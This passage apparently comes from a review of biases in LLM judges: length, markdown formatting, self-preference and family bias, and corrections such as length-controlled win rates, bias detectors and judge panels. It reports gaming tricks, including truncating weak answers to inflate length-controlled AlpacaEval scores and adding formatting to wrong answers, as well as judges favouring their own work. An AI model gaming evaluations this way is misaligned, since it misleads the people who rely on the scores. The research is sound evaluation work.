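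Other studies from 2026 found much larger correlations. Zarei and colleagues found one of about 0.25 for news summaries, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a consistent winner or a decided verdict. They then set a target length for every summary of 10% of its article's length, and a program counted the words and sent the summary back for rewriting until it was within 10% of that target. Asking for a length had not worked well on its own, as GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts met the target only 7% of the time.

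With lengths controlled, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs and the correlation fell to about 0.16. Zarei and colleagues treat the drop as a reduction in verbosity bias. But rewriting a summary to fit a limit can also change its content, so some of the original preference for longer summaries may have been justified.

*MeditronFO* (2026) checked for length bias when comparing a new medical model with another on 516 questions. Its two judges' preferences had correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 with the relative length of the answers. When it repeated the comparison using only pairs of answers within 20% of each other in length, the new model's win rate fell from 58.8% to 56.9% with one judge and from 52.8% to 48.1% with the other. The second drop reverses the apparent winner, although a change that small could be chance.

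Matching by length works only if enough answers have similar lengths. Four other models in the same project typically wrote 2.4 to 3.9 times as much as the models they were built from, so each matched comparison had only 6 to 50 questions.

### Length-controlled win rates

A regression can use every question, including those where the two answers differ greatly in length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies a regression to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer and gives the probability that the model's is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

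The regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right]$$

The logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the model and the baseline.

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the two. This is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

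The second term is the effect of length. It divides the difference between the two lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, by the standard deviation $s$ of that difference across instructions. The tanh function then flattens large differences, since the thousandth extra word should matter less than the hundredth. The coefficient $\phi$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict for this model.

In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how differently the two models respond to difficulty. Without this term, the effect of an unusually hard set of instructions could appear in the regression as an effect of length.

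To predict the result at equal length, Dubois and colleagues set $\ell_m$ equal to $\ell_b$. Since tanh(0) = 0, the second term disappears. They calculate the probability from the other two terms for each of the 805 instructions, then average the probabilities.

Suppose that on one instruction the strength term is -0.2, the instruction term is +0.1 and $\phi$ is 0.9. The model's answer is 300 words longer than the baseline's, and $s$ is also 300. The length term is then 0.9 × tanh(1) = 0.69. The three terms add up to 0.59, which gives a win probability of 64%. At equal length the sum is -0.1 and the probability is 47.5%, so the model's apparent lead came from length. If the answer were 600 words longer than the baseline's, the win probability would rise only from 64% to 68%, because tanh flattens as the length difference grows.

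Adjusting for length made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across 38 models, the adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

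The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every weak answer to a few characters and leave the strong ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. In a test of this trick, the correction raised GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, which reduced the score to 12.2%, still above the uncorrected 3.7%.

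Length control can also move a score further from human opinion. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares raw and length-controlled win rates with human votes on GPT-4 answers written in different ways. People preferred the concise answers to the baseline 10.8% of the time, while the raw win rate was 16.0% and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. For answers written to improve quality, the human rate was 66.7%, the raw rate 70.2% and the length-controlled rate 49.4%.

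This is compatible with the high correlation with Chatbot Arena, which concerns the ranking of different models. A raw win rate estimates which answer the judge prefers as written, while a length-controlled one estimates which it would prefer if both were the same length. If a concise answer leaves out something useful, the adjustment may count that omission as only a difference in length. An alternative in the same work compares each answer with a baseline of similar length. With this method, the judge's win rate for concise answers was 28.4%, close to the 29.6% from people making the same comparison.

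### Formatting

Soumik also tested markdown, which uses symbols to produce headings, bullet points and bold text. Each of 50 pairs had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The last column covers 30 of the pairs, which two people also judged.

| Judge | Markdown preference, all topics | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing | Markdown preferred, 30 pairs |
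|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | -0.45 | 53% |

Formatting had a larger effect than verbosity for four of the five models. Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger than its preference for formatting (+0.44 against +0.40), although Soumik describes the formatting effect as larger for every model.

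The preference for markdown may be partly reasonable, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time in mathematics but had little or no preference for it in creative writing.

The two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, much less often than four of the judges did. The markdown percentages understate the gap between the annotators and Llama, because the judges could call a tie and the annotators could not. Llama preferred prose on only 3% of the pairs, compared with 43% for the annotators. On the signed scale, Llama scored +0.70 and the annotators scored +0.14, almost the same as GPT-4o's +0.13.

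The human check covered only thirty pairs, too few to show how much of the judges' preference for markdown is bias, or whether people also prefer it more in mathematics than in creative writing. The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, a kappa of about 0.06, which is barely above chance. One of them, Soumik, knew what the test was for.

Formatting is easy to exploit because a writer can change it without changing the content. An adversarial agent could add headings and bullet points to a wrong answer. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include other features of an answer as extra terms, which would let it adjust for formatting as it does for length.

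## Do judges favour their own answers?

Some judges favour their own answers, but usually by less than a simple count of their votes suggests. A model that writes good answers should often prefer them, so only a preference that quality does not justify counts as self-preference. Studies that control for quality find that some judges favour themselves, some mark themselves down, and others do neither. In a medical test from 2026, eight judges ranked their own answers 1.2 places higher, on average, than other judges ranked the same answers. Judges also give an item a higher score when the prompt calls it their own work, even if that is false.

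### Recognition or familiarity

Zheng and colleagues discussed the problem in 2023 under the name "self-enhancement bias". Two papers from 2024 offered different explanations. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, pointed to self-recognition. They found that models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more strongly.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, pointed to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a particular model. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), then

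$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text has a perplexity of 4 for that model, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Models mostly write tokens to which they give a high probability, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did.

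The self-recognition explanation requires the judge to detect that it wrote the answer. If familiarity is the cause instead, the judge should give the same advantage to another model's answer whose wording is equally predictable.

### When the judge's own answer is better

Neither explanation is needed if the judge's own answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming whose answers can be checked against an answer key or a set of tests. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The more accurate a model was at the task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

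Most of the stronger models' votes for their own answers were correct. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer and only one of the two was right, its choice was correct 96.6% of the time.

The results were worse when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. Stronger models showed more of it, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

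Even this may not be a preference for the judge's own work, because a model that makes a mistake in a calculation may also accept the same mistake in another model's answer. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how the judge would treat a similar wrong answer that it didn't write.

### Estimating quality separately

Many tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used "gold judgments", the combined votes of three models that were not under test. Its measure, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgments give those answers.

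In one comparison of answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the gold judgments gave Qwen a win rate of 54.5%. Qwen, judging the same answers, gave itself 52.3%, and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. Measured against the gold judgments, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would seem to favour itself, because its figure is higher than Llama's.

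The gold judgments themselves come from LLM judges. These judges agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63% for the stronger model).

The DBG score also penalises judges that can't tell good answers from bad ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. A judge that picked at random would give itself a win rate of 50%. If its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points even without any self-preference.

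Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference and estimated self-preference by regression. In simplified form, their model of a judge's score is

$$\tilde{S} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma \cdot \text{own} + \lambda \cdot \text{family}$$

Here $S$ is the average human score, $\delta$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta$ is how closely the judge follows the human scores. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is self-preference. Likewise, "family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer, as when one version of Claude judges another.

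With $\delta = 0$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, a judge would give 0.40 to another model's answer of quality 0.5 and 0.65 to its own answer of the same quality. A judge that is lenient with everyone has a high $\delta$, which is separate from self-preference in the regression.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to 5,364 answers from nine models, with three human raters per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and judges from both families also favoured other models in their family. Llama 3 8B marked itself down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small, around 0.02 where average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could change which ranked higher.

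The estimate depends on how well the human scores measure quality. If the raters miss a real advantage in the judge's own answers, the regression counts it as self-preference. The raters' average agreement, corrected for chance, was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect), partly because most scores were high. Replacing the human scores with scores from unrelated models gave similar results.

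### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of similar quality. Two models scored 2,000 answers to 100 questions, and the researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 judges then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

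The first number in the table is the share of pairs on which the judge chose its own answer both times. For the baseline, two other models wrote each pair, and one answer was designated in advance. The baseline is the share of these pairs on which the judge chose the designated answer both times. Self-preference is the first number minus the baseline.

| Judge | Chose own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference |
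|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | -0.102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | -0.229 |

Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down, and three showed almost no bias. The average bias across all 20 was only +0.017, so an average over many judges can hide large biases in both directions.

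Kimi-K2-Thinking's negative score means little. It rarely chose the same answer in both orders, and when Yang and colleagues gave it pairs with a large difference in quality, it picked the better answer only 51% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 84% of the time, so its negative score is harder to dismiss.

The baseline is meant to remove general preferences for style, but it can't do so completely. Suppose a judge prefers bullet points and always uses them, while only half of the other models do. It would choose its own answer over those without bullet points, a rate of 0.50. When other models wrote both answers, only a quarter of pairs would have bullet points in the designated answer and not in the other, a rate of 0.25. If the judge decided all the remaining pairs by position, its self-preference would be +0.25 even though it took no account of authorship. Comparing how different judges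 treat the same answer would help show whether its style appeals to everyone or mainly to the model that wrote it.

### Replacing the judge's own wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges treat their own inferior answers differently from those of other models. They begin by splitting a judge's bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = (1 - \text{Acc}) \times \text{ILSP} - \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{LSP})$$

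Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those comparisons. ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its answer is worse. The first part of the formula therefore measures votes that the judge wrongly gives its own answer, and the second measures votes that it wrongly withholds.

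Suppose Acc is 0.6, LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.4. In 100 comparisons, the judge's answer should win 60. The judge picks its own answer in 60 × 0.9 = 54 of those and in 40 × 0.4 = 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70 wins. The bias is 0.4 × 0.4 - 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 - 0.06 = 0.10.

As a control, Roytburg and colleagues take the 40 comparisons that the judge should lose and replace its inferior answer with another model's inferior answer, keeping the question and the better answer the same. If the judge votes for these substitutes with probability 0.35, only 0.40 - 0.35 = 0.05 of its ILSP depends on the judge having written the answer. Of the 16 points of unearned credit, 14 would also have gone to another model's inferior answer, and the other 2 may reflect self-preference.

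They repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those by both Chen groups and the one by Panickssery and colleagues. The table shows some of the results. The substitute column gives the difference between the other two percentages.

| Judge and test | Inferior answers | Vote for own | Vote for substitute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instructions (AlpacaEval) | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | -0.2 |
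| Gemma 2 9B, instructions (AlpacaEval) | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions (MMLU) | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (MATH500) | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | -4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | -17.8 |

The first row supports the random-choice explanation for Qwen2.5-0.5B's high DBG score. The model was no more likely to vote for its own inferior answers than for others', and both rates were close to 50%. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own inferior answers by 20 percentage points in mathematics, though this figure is based on only 20 wrong answers.

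Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty, meaning that judges struggle to assess answers to questions they did badly on themselves. This leaves 10.4% that uncertainty does not explain. Their abstract instead applies the 89.6% figure to the results that remain significant, but their conclusion repeats the 10.4% figure, which supports the first reading.

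The 89.6% figure matches the average percentage reduction across 50 of the 54 results in the paper's main table, excluding the four for news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the substitute to its own answer. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

About half of the results remain significant with the control in place. The share is given as 51% in the abstract, while the main text reports that 50% lose significance. In the table, 28 of 54 results, or 52%, have p-values below 0.05. These include all six results for translation and truthfulness, seven of 11 for MMLU and two of 11 for MATH500. None of the four results for news summaries remain significant.

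The substitutes are imperfect matches because, although each lost to the same better answer, it may have lost by less than the judge's own answer did. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so its negative result may be partly due to those models writing better summaries. For mathematics, factual questions and code, Roytburg and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used only substitutes with the same error, or only models of similar ability.

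### Newer judges

Most of the judges in that study were at least a year old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one.

Their main measure is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank that its own author gave it, where rank 1 is best. The first two columns of the table are based on this difference and on how often each judge ranked its own answer above the others. The last column compares the scores from 0 to 5 that the judges gave separately from the ranks.

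| Judge | Rank from itself | Rank from others | Rank difference | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | -0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | -0.09 |
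| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. The two measures can disagree because a judge's general strictness affects its scores but not its ranks.

Random error can't easily explain the average. A judge that ranked at random would move weak answers up towards the middle and strong ones down, and these shifts would roughly cancel across the whole panel. Claude Opus 5's answers were the strongest, so random error should have made it rank them lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them higher.

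The measure overstates the effect slightly, because the other judges also favour their own answers. If every judge moves its own answer up by $b$ places, it pushes the other seven answers down by an average of $b/7$. The measured difference is then $8b/7$, so 1.22 places corresponds to a bias of about 1.07.

It's less clear that this difference is a mistake. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the judges' scores with doctors' ratings, so GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores for its own answers could be closer to the doctors' ratings than the other judges' scores are. A model may also use the same standard for writing and judging, for example by favouring answers with more caveats. It would then favour its own answers without recognising that it wrote them.

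The effect was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation. For the medical questions, removing the scoring criteria barely changed the effect (1.26 places).

Clear criteria don't remove self-preference, even when a program can check them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether answers met specific requirements, such as avoiding commas or passing a particular software test. They divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it passed failed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

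On programming problems, most judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2, but GPT-OSS 120B reached 6.0 and GPT-5 reached 20.2. A ratio can be large even when both error rates are small, and GPT-5 judged 97% of the requirements correctly.

Difficulty may also raise the ratio. When a model that is strong at programming fails, the problem is probably subtle enough that it would also miss it as a judge, while weaker models fail in more obvious ways. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty, but the ratios above don't compare failures on the same tests. On a medical benchmark without an answer key, GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

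Mikhailov and colleagues also found self-preference using human labels as the reference. They measured how much more a judge favoured a related model than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. This removes any appeal the model's answers have for LLM judges in general. The difference was positive for most combinations of judge, related model and criterion.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

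A judge's own answers carry traces of its style, so it is hard to tell whether the judge favours them because it wrote them or because of how they are written. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models select story elements, such as events or characters, instead of writing. Each of ten models chose 20 elements from the same list of 200, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

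The choices still differed by model, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best.

Self-preference averaged 0.18 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The average fell to 0.003 points without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. This rules out a large average effect in this task, but not self-preference in individual judges. When Chae and colleagues allowed the effect to differ by judge, it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points.

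They then took selections that each judge had scored about equally and labelled them in the prompt as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The same selection scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher with the "own" label, depending on the quality being judged. The true source of the selection had no significant effect.

That gap is the difference between scores under the two labels. Compared with their earlier unlabelled scores, the judges' averages rose by about 0.15 points with the "own" label and fell by about 0.28 with the other, so about two thirds of the gap came from marking down work attributed to another model. The pattern varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for "own" work without clearly lowering the others, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for the other work without clearly raising those for its "own".

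The labels also affected scores for research proposals, though less strongly. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite when they labelled every medical answer with the real name of the model that wrote it. The average rank difference fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The two results are compatible if a judge does not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, but neither study tested this. Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Saraf and colleagues (2025), in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowered them.

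Hiding names is therefore a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough on its own, because the judges in the medical test favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden.

### How large is the effect?

The largest figures for self-preference come from comparisons that don't separate bias from quality. Piaget and colleagues reported a maximum of 73.3 percentage points when models judged dictionary definitions, including their own, but the abstract mentions no adjustment for the quality of the definitions. Such figures can greatly overstate bias. Claude Opus 5 placed its own medical answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, almost 50 points above an even split, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, and the remaining difference was about one place.

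The controlled studies also report different effect sizes, partly because they measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues test whether a judge gives extra credit to its own inferior answers. Ansari and colleagues test whether a judge ranks its own answers higher than other judges do, which can also happen because it applies the same standards when writing and judging. A model could show a large effect on the second measure and none on the first.

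The causes are also unsettled. The label experiment shows that telling a judge it is the author can change its scores, but not that judges recognise their own unlabelled writing. The blind results for story elements count against familiarity, broadly defined, as the cause, since each judge's own choices should have seemed familiar to it. They don't test perplexity directly, because every element was worded the same way for all models.

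Style seems to play a part. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting removes both familiar wording and any clues to authorship, so this result can't separate the two explanations.

Shared habits would also help explain why some judges favour related models. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this figure includes each judge's own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated family bias from bias towards a judge's own answers, and still found family bias in GPT and Claude judges. A judge may therefore not be neutral towards a different model from its own family. The same problem arises when a judge scores agents built on the same model as itself.

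## How much of the bias can be corrected?

Corrections can bring a weak judge up to the level of the others, but they do much less to reduce a bias that most judges share. In Soumik's comparison, the best correction raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-4o's by only 0.7. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if they were independent. One panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges.

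A correction can change the prompt, the judge, the number of calls (as the swap rule does), or the scores afterwards (as length control does).

### Better prompts and repeated calls

Soumik compared nine strategies, one of which was an uncorrected baseline with a minimal prompt. The others included scoring on five criteria, reasoning step by step before the verdict, and taking a majority of three calls. The "combined" strategy puts the scoring and reasoning in one prompt, then applies the swap rule, so it needs two calls. The table shows agreement with the human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and with the correct answers on 200 LLMBar pairs.

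| Judge | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, baseline | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
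| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Soumik tested 20 combinations of judge and correction on MT-Bench. With that many tests, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so Soumik applied a stricter threshold. Three gains passed it: Claude Sonnet 4 with the combined strategy (11.5 points) and with reasoning alone (7.3 points), and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy (7.5 points). Parts of the article report only two, probably because they rely on a different test. Claude's gain from reasoning has a p-value of 0.0009 in a regression, which passes the threshold of about 0.0028 for the third-strongest result, but 0.004 in a simpler paired test, which does not.

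Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy had the best result, at 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, for about $0.001 per comparison. Claude with the same strategy reached 69.5% agreement for about $0.015. The gap is only six pairs out of 400, so the data support the claim that the cheaper model did about as well for a fifteenth of the price, but not Soumik's stronger conclusion that a cheaper model can outperform the leading ones.

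Higher agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has become less biased. Claude called 98 pairs a tie with the minimal prompt and 14 when it reasoned first, so part of its gain in agreement may come from naming a winner more often. With the combined strategy, Claude agreed with people more often, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced it to 0.49. No strategy reduced verbosity bias in all the judges.

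The best strategy also depends on the data. The combined strategy raised Llama's agreement by 4.5 points on MT-Bench and lowered it by 13 on LLMBar, where ties count as errors. Reasoning alone did not lower any judge's score on either benchmark, which makes it the safer default for an untested judge. Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025, so they do not cover the newest models.

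### What a ceiling near 70% means

An agreement rate of 71% is better than it sounds, because the human labellers in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other only 63% to 67% of the time when ties were included.

A judge can exceed these figures without being better than people. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. Two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a judge that always picks A, the more popular answer, agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

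The same reasoning gives a rough limit for MT-Bench. If two people agree 65% of the time, a judge that always gave the most popular of the three verdicts would match a random person between 65% and 79% of the time. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The higher one applies if 79% of people choose the same verdict on every pair and the rest split evenly between the other two. At 71.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash could be at the limit or up to about 8 points below it.

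A judge at this limit could still be biased, because it would copy any bias in the human votes. The limit doesn't apply to tasks with a correct answer, such as those in LLMBar, so Claude's 87.0% there leaves clear room for improvement.

### A second model that checks for bias

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to check the judge's verdicts, rather than changing the judge's prompt. This model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis ending in "yes" or "no" on whether the verdict is biased. If it finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias, up to a set number of rounds.

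To create training examples, they altered questions in four ways:

- For verbosity bias, they cut the correct answer to a mathematics problem down to its final number and left a long wrong answer unchanged.
- For position bias, they swapped the order of the answers.
- For bandwagon bias, they added a false statement that 90% of people preferred the worse answer.
- For sentiment bias, they rewrote the correct answer in a gloomy tone and the wrong ones in a cheerful tone.

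A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right before the change and wrong after it. The detector learned from about 1,670 examples, each with an explanation written by a larger model.

With an 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges on the altered questions rose by 37.2 points for verbosity, 9.9 for bandwagon and 8.5 for sentiment. The reported average gain of 18.5 points is the mean of these three figures. It excludes position bias, which was measured mainly by consistency (up 7.2 points). Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 20.2% to 92.0% on the verbosity test.

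That test is extreme, since real judging rarely involves comparing a bare number with a page of wrong working. The detector had also trained on examples built the same way. The gains were much smaller on questions from LLMBar and JudgeBench. The 8-billion-parameter detector added only 1 to 2 points on average, and a 14-billion-parameter version added about 5 to 11.

The detector may also help by solving the problem itself. When GPT-4o received only the detector's "yes" or "no", its accuracy on the verbosity test rose from 71.6% to 76.4%. With the full analysis, which compares the answers, it rose to 91.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the analysis, and any competent second opinion might produce some of it. Giving the judge a second opinion that didn't mention bias would test this.

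A judge may also refuse to change its verdict. Yang, Bao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among the most likely to refuse, and that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were the most likely to be wrong when they refused. Sometimes the judge is right to refuse, because the detector can be wrong. Even the largest detector classified only 82.8% of test verdicts correctly. The extra check took about 1.5 seconds and cost about $0.0024 per example, more than twice what a whole comparison cost in Soumik's cheapest successful setup.

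### Panels of judges

Another approach is to ask several different models and combine their verdicts. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularised this with a panel of three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel had a kappa of 0.763 with human graders, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4 alone, at less than a seventh of the cost. The prompt accounted for much of that gap, since telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725. The best member of the panel reached 0.749 alone.

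The case for a panel rests on independence. If judges make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote outvotes most of them, but a mistake that every judge makes survives the vote. The usual measure of this is the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $r$ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging the judges' scores divides the error variance by $n$ if their errors are independent, but only by $n_{\text{eff}}$ if they are correlated. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation can never raise this above 1/0.5 = 2.

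*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. Three of the four tasks use passages that 100 people had labelled, for example by whether one sentence follows from another. The fourth is RewardBench. The last column shows the panel's estimated accuracy if each judge had kept its own error rate but the errors had been independent.

| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
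|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even a unanimous verdict was weaker evidence than it seemed. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

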